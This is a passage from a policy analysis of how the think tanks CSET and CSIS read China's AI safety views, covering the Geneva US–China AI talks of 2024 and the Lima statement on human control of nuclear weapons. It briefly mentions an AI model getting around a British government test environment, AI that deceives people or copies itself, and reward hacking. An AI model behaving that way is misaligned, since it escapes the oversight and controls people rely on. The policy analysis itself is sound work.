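They also depend on how one Chinese term is translated. In an interview with Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, Hannas and Chang said that Chinese documents use the term interchangeably with the English "artificial general intelligence". Their team had read thousands of such documents. In the 2025 study, however, they accept that in some contexts the term means only "general-purpose" AI. A Chinese plan that uses it may therefore be about versatile chatbots rather than human-level machines.

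### Xi's speech to the Politburo in two translations

In April 2025 Xi led the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, in its first study session on AI since 2018. Both centers translated the state news agency's account, so their introductions show what each thought American readers should notice.

CSET's introduction to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) begins with Chinese superiority in AI, domestic chips and software, and faster scientific research, then adds that Xi "mentioned AI risks in his speech as well". The list of takeaways in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* begins with government support and education. It then stresses the urgency of new laws, risk warnings and an emergency response system, and ends with global standards, without mentioning chips.

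The centers also translate Xi's goal for AI differently, as to "win superiority" in CSET's version and to "gain an advantage" in CSIS's. The Chinese word, *youshi* (优势), usually means "advantage", so CSET's translation sounds somewhat more combative than the original.

Neither center claimed that Xi had warned about loss of control, and the text would not have supported that claim. Only one of the six paragraphs on his speech covers risk, and in it he asks for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. "Controllable" can mean under human command, but Chinese officials also use it for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Xi used a form of the word in this second sense earlier in the speech, when he called for "autonomously controllable" hardware and software.

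CSET later translated Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025), an account of a November session on internet governance. According to CSET's introduction, Xi appeared to see AI more as helping the Party control the internet than as threatening that control. This is in tension with Hannas's view that the leadership fears large models as a source of subversion. But the session was about online discourse, so it is weak evidence of whether Xi worries that AI could escape control.

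### Commentary published by CSIS

In April 2024, CSIS's Interpret: China project published the views of Rebecca Arcesati and Rogier Creemers in *Chinese Assessments of AI*. Arcesati works at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin and Creemers at Leiden University, so these are not the views of CSIS staff.

They commented on four newly translated texts: an academic article on ChatGPT and national security, a government institute's white paper on AI-generated content, remarks by a vice minister of science, and a report of a cabinet meeting on rural revitalization. CSIS did not explain why it grouped these texts.

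Arcesati found that online information and network security were the top concerns. She also noted that the academics feared the United States would use its lead in AI to preserve its dominance. Creemers concluded that Beijing's first priority was managing risks, particularly threats to "regime integrity", while using AI to change the country's economic growth model. Neither discussed AI escaping human control.

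That omission is weak evidence about Beijing's views, because four texts are a small sample and one is mainly about the countryside. CSIS also did not give the two scholars TC260's warning, published about five weeks earlier, that AI might deceive people or copy itself.

### Xi's 2026 speech and China's global proposals

Xi went further in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. He called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

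Arcesati returned to the subject in the *Forum*, where DigiChina, a Stanford project, collected expert comments on the speech. She wrote that the speech contained Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI. The ministry's English summary omits the phrase, so readers who don't know Chinese could easily miss the change. Arcesati still doubted that China's leaders share the worry of many AI safety researchers that AI may pursue goals its developers did not intend. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before had used "control" more broadly, to include preserving human judgment and power.

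In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consulting firm Eurasia Group noted that Xi had given risk a prominent place in his remarks, while leaders had usually mentioned it near the end of theirs. She linked the change to the progress of Chinese models, because Chinese leaders could treat the dangers of the most capable systems as distant when their country's models lagged behind. She wrote that it remained to be seen whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic".

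China also wants a larger role in writing international rules. In 2023 it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which TC260 says its framework is meant to implement. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point plan to carry out the initiative, according to *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American standards institute ANSI. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It began work a year later with 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

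In 2024 TC260 had supported an international institution within the UN system, but WAICO is outside it. At the launch, Xi mainly offered practical help for developing countries, including 5,000 places in training programs and seminars and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. These offers give governments a reason to join whether or not they worry about loss of control.

Arcesati had already predicted in her 2024 commentary for CSIS that Beijing would concentrate on developing countries. She based this on the academic article on ChatGPT, which proposed new regional organizations to share AI models and data.

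### Is the concern sincere?

Beijing's concern about catastrophic AI risk may be sincere and growing, or officials may be talking about safety to justify content control, improve China's standing abroad or win relief from American export controls.

| Motive | What it predicts | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere concern | Warnings to Chinese audiences that become more detailed and lead to duties for developers | Framework 2.0; guidelines on AI agents | Few firm duties so far |
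| Content control | Rules that mostly concern what models write or show | The generative AI standards | Attention to weapons and emergency shutdown |
| Standing abroad | Warnings aimed at foreign governments | WAICO; official English versions of the framework | Release of the framework at a domestic event |
| Relief from export controls | Safety promises that depend on looser controls | Complaints about US policy alongside appeals for safety | No such condition in the framework or Xi's speech |

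Sheehan and Singer give the best evidence about the intended audience. If TC260 had written version 2.0 mainly for foreigners, the obvious place to release it would have been the UN General Assembly the following week, but China used that occasion to propose spreading the use of AI instead. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks, and some standards for labeling AI-generated content that followed from version 1.0 had already taken effect. The framework therefore has uses inside China, although labeling has little to do with loss of control.

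Chinese scientists also address their warnings mainly to one another. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, which suggests the warnings are not meant to impress foreigners. But this is evidence of the scientists' views, and the leaders who hear them may have other priorities.

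Rules for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are a better sign of official concern. The Straits Times reports that in May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. "Loss of control" here might cover something as ordinary as an agent deleting a company's files, so the guidelines are only partial evidence of concern about AI seizing power.

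One state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that general AI could escape control but ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. A think tank that wanted only to impress foreign safety advocates would have had little reason to play down the risk, so the ranking looks more like a considered judgment. That judgment may change as Chinese models improve. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

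China's institutions for this work are new. In February 2025, leading experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they present as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the launch as part of a more concrete Chinese discussion of catastrophic risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* credits the association with strong expertise but describes obstacles to its influence.

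If Beijing is sincerely concerned, it should also be willing to make some sacrifices, but the evidence for this is weaker. In July 2026 Xi repeated China's commitment to open-source AI despite the dangers TC260 had described. Kendra Schaefer of the consulting firm Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, still expected more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

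*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when the head of the American AI company Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Beijing's warnings may still be sincere, since a government that thinks it is behind could fear the technology and also suspect that a slowdown would keep it behind.

State Security Minister Chen Yixin's essay that month shows how closely political and technical fears are connected. A security official would see both an AI system that nobody can control and one that a rival controls as threats to the state. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen listed six AI risks, including one to the security of the political regime. He also warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

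Relief from export controls is the least supported of the suggested motives. In his July speech, Xi appealed for human control and then called for opposing the "overstretching" of national security in AI. Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, reported this as a criticism of American limits on sharing technology. Xi did not say that China would make AI safer only if Washington lifted those limits. Chinese negotiators may have set that condition in private, but confirming it would require a record of the talks.

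The evidence suggests that Beijing is concerned about losing control of AI, but gives this lower priority than economic development and political control. Sheehan moved toward this view over time. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan 2024) found safety rising on Beijing's agenda but still tied to geopolitical competition. A year later, he and Singer thought the greater technical detail in version 2.0 might mean Beijing was "giving real weight" to what had been mostly symbolic language. Hannas and colleagues' explanation, published eight months before version 2.0, accounts well for the content rules but not for TC260's proposal of an emergency shutdown for AI that escapes human control.

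## What did the two centers expect of official AI talks, up to Geneva in May 2024?

CSET authors hoped that talks with China could make AI accidents less likely. Writing for CSET in 2019, Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania proposed a series of small cooperative steps, starting with shared definitions. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official at CSIS, doubted that China's military would take part. In 2022 he disclosed that it had twice refused to discuss AI risks with the Pentagon. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. They exchanged views and complaints but announced no results, and no second round followed under Biden.

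### Imbrie and Kania's proposals

*AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a December 2019 CSET brief by Imbrie and Kania, dealt with military AI and covered Russia as well as China. Imbrie and Kania feared that armed forces competing for an advantage would deploy unreliable or untested AI. Machine learning systems can fail unexpectedly in real conditions, and an enemy can corrupt their data or exploit flaws in their algorithms. Rival militaries' systems may also interact in ways that nobody predicted, and a technical fault could start a conflict that neither side wanted.

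Each power therefore has a reason to care about the safety of its rivals' weapons. But Imbrie and Kania acknowledged a serious drawback. Help that makes a rival's AI less likely to fail also makes it more useful in war, so the rival may deploy it sooner. They did not resolve this trade-off, but they recommended starting with steps that gave little away. They set these out in a shorter article, CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, which the news site Defense One published in January 2020:

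1. Agree on definitions of basic terms, and explain to each other how they develop and use military AI.
2. Review existing safety research together, and collaborate on a few topics such as standards for checking self-driving vehicles.
3. Hold unofficial talks, and talks that mix officials with outside experts, on specific technical problems. One is "reward hacking", in which an AI system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.
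4. Develop common methods of testing AI systems, which the militaries could later discuss with each other.
5. Add AI safety to existing US–China and US–Russia talks on cybersecurity, nuclear issues and strategic stability.
6. If the early steps work, share research that makes accidental use of weapons less likely.

The two authors noted that Beijing's idea of AI safety included social stability as well as technical reliability, so definitions were a sensible place to start.

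Gupta (2020), in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)*, describes other ideas from the full brief, including having each country translate and interpret the other's work and discussing how each government weighs false alarms against missed threats. A warning system that rarely misses an attack will usually raise more false alarms, so it would help Washington to know which error Beijing preferred to risk.

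The precedent for sharing safety technology was the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The United States developed these locks during the Cold War and offered to share them. A lock protects both sides without making a warhead more destructive, and a device that shut down a straying nuclear drone would also protect both sides. The precedent fits shared testing methods less well. Gupta's example is checking whether a system can tell military targets from civilian ones, but a system that does this well is also a better weapon.

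Imbrie and Kania wanted the exchanges they proposed to be as reciprocal as possible, and they warned American participants about spying and the loss of technology. They also said that talks on AI ethics and safety in China had to address Beijing's use of facial recognition against Uyghurs. But they did not advise Washington to withhold safety talks until China made concessions on human rights or trade. They thought the danger of accidents justified talking even when the two sides did not trust each other.

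### Allen's account of two refusals

In CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, published in May 2022, Allen wrote that the Pentagon had twice asked the Chinese military for a dialogue on reducing AI risks. Both times the Chinese military refused to allow the topic on the agenda. The requests came during Allen's time at the Defense Department, where he was director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center before joining CSIS. The requests and refusals were unclassified, but the US government had never publicly acknowledged them.

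Allen favored such talks. He argued that even if the United States prevented every AI accident in its own forces, faults in Chinese and Russian systems would still endanger it. For example, a Chinese early-warning system might wrongly report an American surprise attack, and China might then start a war believing it was striking back. A US national commission on AI had recommended in March 2021 that the Pentagon discuss this kind of danger with the Chinese military.

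Prominent Chinese figures had also publicly called for dialogue on AI. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2020 that the two countries would need more rules on AI, and Fu Ying, a senior legislator, published similar appeals. Allen thought Beijing was improving its reputation by calling for dialogue while avoiding the drawbacks of taking part. He saw the same gap between words and actions on autonomous weapons. At the United Nations, China had supported a ban on using them but not on developing them, and Chinese companies were exporting weapons they advertised as capable of killing autonomously.

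Allen also explained why talks with Chinese diplomats would not be enough. China's military is part of the Communist Party, while the Foreign Ministry is part of the government. Xi leads both, but the ministry has limited authority to speak for the armed forces. Allen concluded that the United States knew very little about how the Chinese military tested its AI or prevented accidents, and he considered this secrecy a danger in itself.

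He offered no remedy. Washington was already open about its own safety work, so China had little reason to give anything in return. He suggested that perhaps nobody could persuade the Chinese military to talk, but other countries should at least know which side was refusing.

Allen's position at the Pentagon makes his testimony valuable, but he did not say when the department made the requests or what reasons the Chinese military gave. Chinese officers may have feared exposing weaknesses, or may not have had an agreed position to present. Researchers could also learn about Chinese military thinking from published articles. CSET's *Key Takeaways for "China's Military AI Roadblocks"* summarizes a study of 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which defense experts described problems with developing and using military AI. Such articles can show what worries Chinese specialists,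 but they are a poor guide to what a commander would do if a warning system raised a false alarm.

### The agreement in California

Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI on November 15, 2023, at the Filoli estate in Woodside, California. The White House summary, archived by The American Presidency Project, had one sentence on the talks, describing them as a way to reduce the dangers of advanced AI and make the technology safer. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported the agreement without mentioning risk or safety.

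Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment called the agreement a "modest deliverable" and said the form and substance of the talks remained unclear. The public accounts did not specify who would attend, how often they would meet, what they were supposed to produce, or whether the talks would cover weapons or chip controls. An American official could take the agreement to be about dangerous AI models, while a Chinese official could reasonably think that "talks on AI" included American limits on AI chips.

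The summit also restored several military channels, including regular defense policy talks. Allen had wanted this type of contact, but the White House did not connect it with AI. The military contacts also resumed sooner than the AI meeting, which took place six months after the summit. The two countries' top generals spoke in December and lower-ranking defense officials met in January, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024).

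### What happened in Geneva

American officials had limited aims for the Geneva meeting. *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (Keaten, 2024) reports that they told reporters at a briefing they would describe how the United States was handling AI risks, including through voluntary commitments by leading companies and required safety tests. According to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, they wanted to prevent a "miscalculation" that could lead to conflict, and they ruled out technical collaboration. That excluded the joint research that Imbrie and Kania had proposed.

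Each government published its own account the next day. The White House National Security Council (NSC) released *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (Watson, 2024). The Chinese Foreign Ministry posted its account on social media, and Geopolitechs translated it.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Tarun Chhabra of the NSC and Seth Center of the State Department | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
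| Agencies | White House, State Department, Commerce Department | Foreign Ministry, Ministry of Science and Technology, National Development and Reform Commission, Cyberspace Administration, Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Party's central foreign affairs office |
| Main message | Countries will benefit from AI only if it is safe, secure and trustworthy | AI should put people first, and the UN should lead on global rules |
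| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| Future contact | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the two presidents agreed in California |

The two accounts agree on who led the meeting and which agencies came. Both governments described the discussion as constructive, but each reported only its own complaint. Watson mentioned American concerns about misuse, and the Foreign Ministry mentioned China's protest about restrictions.

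Watson also did not explain what "misuse" meant. Geopolitechs took it to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses, and suggested that the Biden administration needed to raise these issues for voters at home. China-US Focus described American worries about AI-assisted election interference and alleged Chinese malware in US infrastructure. If Watson meant such things, the complaint was mainly about how the Chinese state used AI rather than about accidents or loss of control.

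China's complaint was easier to interpret. The Commerce Department had limited China's access to advanced AI chips, and in August 2023 Biden had ordered restrictions on American investment in its AI industry (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). The English version of the complaint is slightly milder than the original, because the Chinese word translated as "pressure", *daya* (打压), usually means "suppression".

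These complaints left little room for agreement. China could have addressed the American complaint by changing how its security services used AI, and the United States could have addressed the Chinese one by relaxing its trade rules, but neither change would have made a dangerous AI model easier to control.

Geopolitechs describes a similar division in earlier discussions among experts. The Americans mostly wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, such as the use of AI to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Most of the Chinese experts were more concerned about China's right to develop AI and the limits of American sanctions. Some of them also thought China was ahead in regulation and doubted Washington would regulate its own companies, since Congress had not passed a law. This is one participant's impression, but it matches what the two governments emphasized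 after Geneva.

Geopolitechs suggested that Beijing might be linking AI governance to chip controls. The Foreign Ministry's account supports this only weakly, because it includes a protest but does not make cooperation on safety depend on any change in American policy.

### Did the wrong people attend?

Some analysts have blamed the choice of delegates for the lack of progress. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wrote that the meeting stalled because political and technical counterparts did not match up. The newsletter Geopolitechs noted that China put its North America department in charge instead of its arms control department, which handles international negotiations on AI. It took this as a sign that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relationship with Washington, with AI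 safety secondary.

The agency lists only partly support this explanation. China sent the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates chatbots, and two ministries that deal with science and industry. On the US side, Chhabra and Center held policy posts. Neither government published a full list of participants, so outsiders cannot tell how many people on either side could have discussed, say, how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

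China did not list its defense ministry among the participants, which fits Allen's warning that talks led by diplomats would not reach the Chinese military. The United States did not list the Pentagon either, so the omission is not evidence of a third refusal.

### What CSET and CSIS analysts said about the meeting

CSET's analysts commented on Geneva mainly in short remarks to reporters. According to CSET's website, Sam Bresnick told the Associated Press before the meeting that it was a chance for the Americans to better understand how China defines and tries to reduce AI risks. This was a modest hope, since the Americans could learn something just by listening.

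Helen Toner told the same agency afterward that the "real verdict" on the talks would be whether they continued, according to Newsday. Later that month she also commented for a *Foreign Policy* article on US–China meetings, *Are U.S.-China Talks Accomplishing Anything?*

Toner's test is useful because anyone can check whether another meeting took place, while only the participants know how much they learned. It also makes sense for a first meeting, which could hardly have settled much. But it measures whether talks continue, not what they achieve. Two governments could pass by meeting every year to repeat the same complaints, or fail even though their only meeting prevented an accident.

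A CSIS podcast episode with a segment on what to expect from the dialogue came out on May 20, 2024, six days after the Geneva meeting, according to Chartable's podcast listing *AI at the G7 Leaders Summit, Apple and OpenAI's Partnership*. A second episode, *AI Seoul Summit, U.S.-China AI Safety Readout, and the Zhousidun Dataset*, followed on June 3 and included about eight minutes on the latest news from the talks. CSIS posted it with a one-sentence description and no transcript, so Allen's 2022 commentary is a better guide to the doubts at CSIS, although it predates the meeting and covers only the military.

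### Applying Toner's test

The Geneva talks had not passed Toner's test by the time Biden left office in January 2025, because the two governments had not held a second official round. In May 2024, Geopolitechs called the meeting "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but took both governments' positive language to mean that another round was likely. Neither government had said whether or when they would meet again.

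The two governments continued some discussion of AI after Geneva. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, after what CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) called "a year of grinding diplomacy". In May 2026, two years after Geneva, Washington and Beijing agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The dialogue could generously be said to have continued, but reviving it took another summit and a different American president.

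It is hard to say why the talks lapsed or which government was less willing to meet again. The November 2023 agreement had set no schedule, and an American election was approaching. A week after Geneva, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, predicted that the general state of US–China relations would affect how well later talks worked.

The Carnegie Endowment judged in 2026 that Geneva had "failed to deliver meaningful progress". That fairly describes the public results, but it does not show that Imbrie and Kania were wrong about cooperation. According to Gupta's summary, they advised starting with small, concrete problems, while the Geneva agenda covered AI risks, global governance and anything else that concerned either side. The first step on the CSET list was to agree on shared definitions. The two governments announced none, so they never got far enough to test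 the more ambitious steps.

Bresnick's hope may have been at least partly fulfilled. China's Foreign Ministry said that both sides had presented their views of AI risks and their measures for dealing with them, so the Americans heard the Chinese position directly. It is unknown whether they learned anything they could not have read in a translation. Chow reported that in July 2026 former officials again argued that such talks could give Washington insight into Chinese advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

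Allen's doubts were more justified, though not completely. He had warned that China could improve its reputation by calling for dialogue without offering much. Just before Geneva, a Carnegie fellow quoted in Semafor's *China and US hold AI talks in Geneva this week* said that Beijing wanted to strengthen its image as "a responsible power". But China sent officials from six government and Party bodies, and Xi later agreed to the statement on nuclear weapons. So Beijing was willing to discuss at least one military use of AI at the highest level, even though its armed forces had refused to discuss the subject with the Pentagon.

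## What did the November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons settle, and how did the centers judge it?

Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on November 16, 2024, that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set no specific limits on AI in the steps before that decision, such as detecting an attack or advising a leader how to respond, and they created no way to check compliance. Neither CSIS nor CSET appears to have published a study devoted to the statement. But analysts at both centers had already studied how AI might affect military decisions, and many of the dangers they described arise in the steps before a decision to use nuclear weapons.

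### What the two governments published

The commitment is one sentence long. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi both endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government included the sentence in its own account of the meeting. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts on November 17, Beijing time, first *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) and then, about three and a half hours later, its spokesperson's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

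| Subject | White House | China's first account | China's second account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | "Affirmed" | "Stressed" | "Affirmed" |
| Dealing with AI risks and making AI safer | Yes | No | Yes |
| International cooperation and AI for good | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Caution in developing military AI | Yes | No | Yes |

The spokesperson's version is close to the American text on every point, which shows that Beijing accepted the wording on AI risk and military AI as well as the nuclear sentence. Someone who read only China's first account might conclude that Beijing had rejected that wording and accepted only the nuclear sentence. The ministry did not explain the difference between the two Chinese accounts.

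Biden and Xi's statement mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but some summaries make it broader. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes an agreement to avoid giving AI control of "nuclear weapons systems", which could include warning satellites and communications. Others have called the statement a promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a machine cannot proceed until a person acts, but that phrase comes from an earlier, broader American pledge.

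### The American pledge of 2022

The United States had made its own promise two years earlier to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* quotes this promise from the Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's public statement of nuclear policy. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that the Biden administration added an explicit prohibition in a national security memorandum in October 2024.

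The American pledge also covers "informing", meaning the warnings and advice that reach the president, and "executing", meaning carrying out the order. Neither word appears in the Lima sentence, so the United States promised less in its joint statement with China than it had already promised on its own. China's agreement to that sentence does not commit it to the broader American pledge.

### Why China had held back

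American officials had wanted an agreement at the California summit in November 2023. Beforehand, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said the White House was interested in limiting AI in nuclear command and control, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). Another expert told the outlet that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree not to let AI control nuclear weapons.

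The two presidents did not agree on the nuclear weapons statement in California. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, they did not set up formal talks on the subject either, and left Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, to keep talking with Wang Yi, China's top foreign affairs official. China also refused in 2024 to join a Seoul declaration that a reporter in Lima described to Sullivan as ruling out AI in nuclear launches.

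Sullivan would not say that day why Beijing had changed its position. After leaving office, he wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan 2026) that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He explained that Chinese officials distrusted American proposals for reducing risk, and that because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, an agreement with Washington would separate Beijing from Moscow. This is an American negotiator's account of Chinese motives, but it does explain why Beijing was reluctant to make a promise that seemed so easy.

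In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter asked Sullivan how imminent the threat behind the agreement was. He replied that he did not believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He worried instead that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field, and he said of the agreement that "you need to start somewhere."

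He also called the statement nuclear risk reduction, his term for practices that help governments avoid mistakes and miscalculation. He distinguished this from arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it puts them.

### The chain of a nuclear decision

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* divides command systems into early warning, decision-making and force deployment. The table divides the process further, into five links, to help judge what Biden and Xi agreed. Its last two columns are an interpretation of the two texts, since neither government has published a list of what it thinks the texts cover.

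| Link | What happens | What AI could do | Lima statement | US pledge of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites and radars pick up a possible launch | Sort signals from sensors | Not covered | Human involved if the step is critical |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real and how large it is | Identify missiles and predict their paths | Not covered | Human involved if the step is critical |
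| Options | Planners prepare possible responses | Draft responses and rank them | Not covered | Human involved if the step is critical |
| Decision | A leader orders or withholds nuclear use | Choose whether to launch | Covered | Covered |
| Transmission | The order travels to the forces, which carry it out | Route and authenticate messages | Unclear | Human involved if the step is critical |

The Lima promise leaves much open. Suppose a warning program reports with 97 percent confidence that twelve missiles are on their way. A second program compares three responses and recommends an immediate counterattack. The president has ten minutes, sees no reason to doubt the warning, and gives the order. Even if the missiles were a software error, the government has kept its promise, because a human made the decision.

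This danger remains even when a program is highly accurate, because real attacks are so rare. If a program examines 10,000 harmless events a year and misreads one in 10,000, it will raise about one false alarm a year. An officer who hears that the program is "99.99 percent accurate" may think an alarm is almost certainly real, even though every alarm so far has been false.

The transmission link is harder to classify. A computer that only carries a president's order has not made the decision. But a leader could also, in peacetime, instruct a machine to launch if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the capital. One government could argue that the leader made the decision by giving that instruction, and another that nobody was in control when the missiles left. Biden and Xi did not say which reading is correct.

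Some risks do not fit into the chain. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, separately covers AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons and each side's confidence that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. For example, if AI helped one country find the other's mobile missiles, the second country might feel pressure to fire them early, even with humans in control throughout.

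Ordinary military software can also affect nuclear decisions. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that image recognition tools and language models used for mission analysis can amplify other information that shapes those decisions. A rule that applied only to systems labeled "nuclear" would not cover these tools.

### The CSIS debate on the open links

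CSIS's Project on Nuclear Issues held a debate on January 24, 2025, about whether the United States should rely more on AI in nuclear command and control. According to CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), Sarah Mineiro, a nonresident senior associate at CSIS, argued for greater use. Paul Scharre, a guest from another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued against it. Both opposed letting AI order a launch, the one decision that the Lima statement clearly covers, but they disagreed about using AI in other parts of nuclear command and control.

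Mineiro said that AI was already used in almost the whole system, including to analyze missile warnings. An intercontinental missile leaves about 25 to 30 minutes for a response, and she argued that faster processing would give the president more of that time to think. She also wanted to use AI in planning and wargames. She told the audience that she was probably exaggerating her position for the debate, and she later said AI was less suited to choosing a response than to sorting data.

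Scharre answered that a person can be in the loop without being in control. In 2003 the highly automated Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft while nominally under the control of human operators, who did not understand what it was doing. He feared the same with nuclear weapons, where operators might come to trust a system that worked well in peacetime but then failed in a crisis unlike anything in its training data.

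Scharre's counterexample was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who received a warning in 1983 that five American missiles were coming. Petrov thought a real surprise attack would involve far more than five, and he knew that the warning satellites were new, so he reported a malfunction. Scharre doubted that an AI system would have taken those two facts into account. AI models have improved greatly since he spoke, but there is still no record of a nuclear war for them to learn from.

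Scharre accepted some uses, including recognizing mobile missile launchers in images, but rejected software that would predict a surprise attack. He distinguished tasks with plenty of data and a clear right answer from judgments that depend on context. This distinction would be a more useful starting point for US–China talks than a general ban on "AI in nuclear command", which Mineiro's account suggests would require dismantling systems already in use.

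### Why compliance is hard to verify

Sullivan pointed out that inspectors cannot count algorithms the way they count missiles and warheads, let alone establish everything an algorithm can do. A satellite photograph of a command post would look the same whether an officer or a program had written the recommendation on the screen. Even if inspectors examined the software, its owner could change it after they left.

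No government is likely to let foreign inspectors examine the system it uses to confirm an attack. An American who learned how China's system works would also learn how to deceive or disable it. Both countries therefore have a reason to refuse inspection even if they are honoring the commitment, so a refusal would not show whether they are.

Even with access, inspectors could not answer the most difficult question, which is whether an officer would ever overrule the machine. They might confirm that no missile can be launched without the officer's approval, but not how the officer would decide. Heather Williams, who directs the CSIS nuclear project, asked Mineiro whether investigators could always trace who was responsible if AI had contributed to a bad decision. "No. You would not," Mineiro replied. If a government might not be able to reconstruct its own decision, a rival could hardly verify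 it from outside.

The two militaries could still describe their procedures to each other, answer questions, and work through a simulated false alarm together. This would give each side a better idea of what the other means by "human control", and contradictory answers might reveal a problem, but it would not prove compliance.

### What the centers' analysts said about the statement

Scharre gave the most favorable verdict at the CSIS event, calling China's agreement "a huge diplomatic win". He thought the next step was to work out what it meant in practice and turn it into internal guidance on permitted uses of AI. In a later War on the Rocks article (2026), he and Michael Depp were more restrained, calling the agreement a "valuable first step" with much work left. These are the views of CNAS staff, although CSIS hosted the event.

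Williams was more cautious. She told the audience that the statement was "something to watch" and suggested that the United States could raise human control in any arms control talks with Russia, which had been reluctant to accept such language. She did not say how much she thought China's promise was worth. In December 2025, CSIS (2025) published a collection from her project that included Andrew Fishberg's paper on trust, blame and AI in nuclear arms control.

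CSET's newsletter of November 21, 2024, came out five days after the meeting but did not mention the statement. It led with what Trump's election victory meant for AI policy and linked to staff reactions to the October US security memorandum, including contributions from Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco. One issue is weak evidence of what the center thought, but the newsletter's editors evidently did not consider the Lima meeting among the month's main AI news.

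The same newsletter announced a report by Probasco, Lauren Kahn and Ronnie Kinoshita on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Scharre described this weakness in the Patriot crews, and a promise of human control does not correct it.

### Chinese defense experts' doubts

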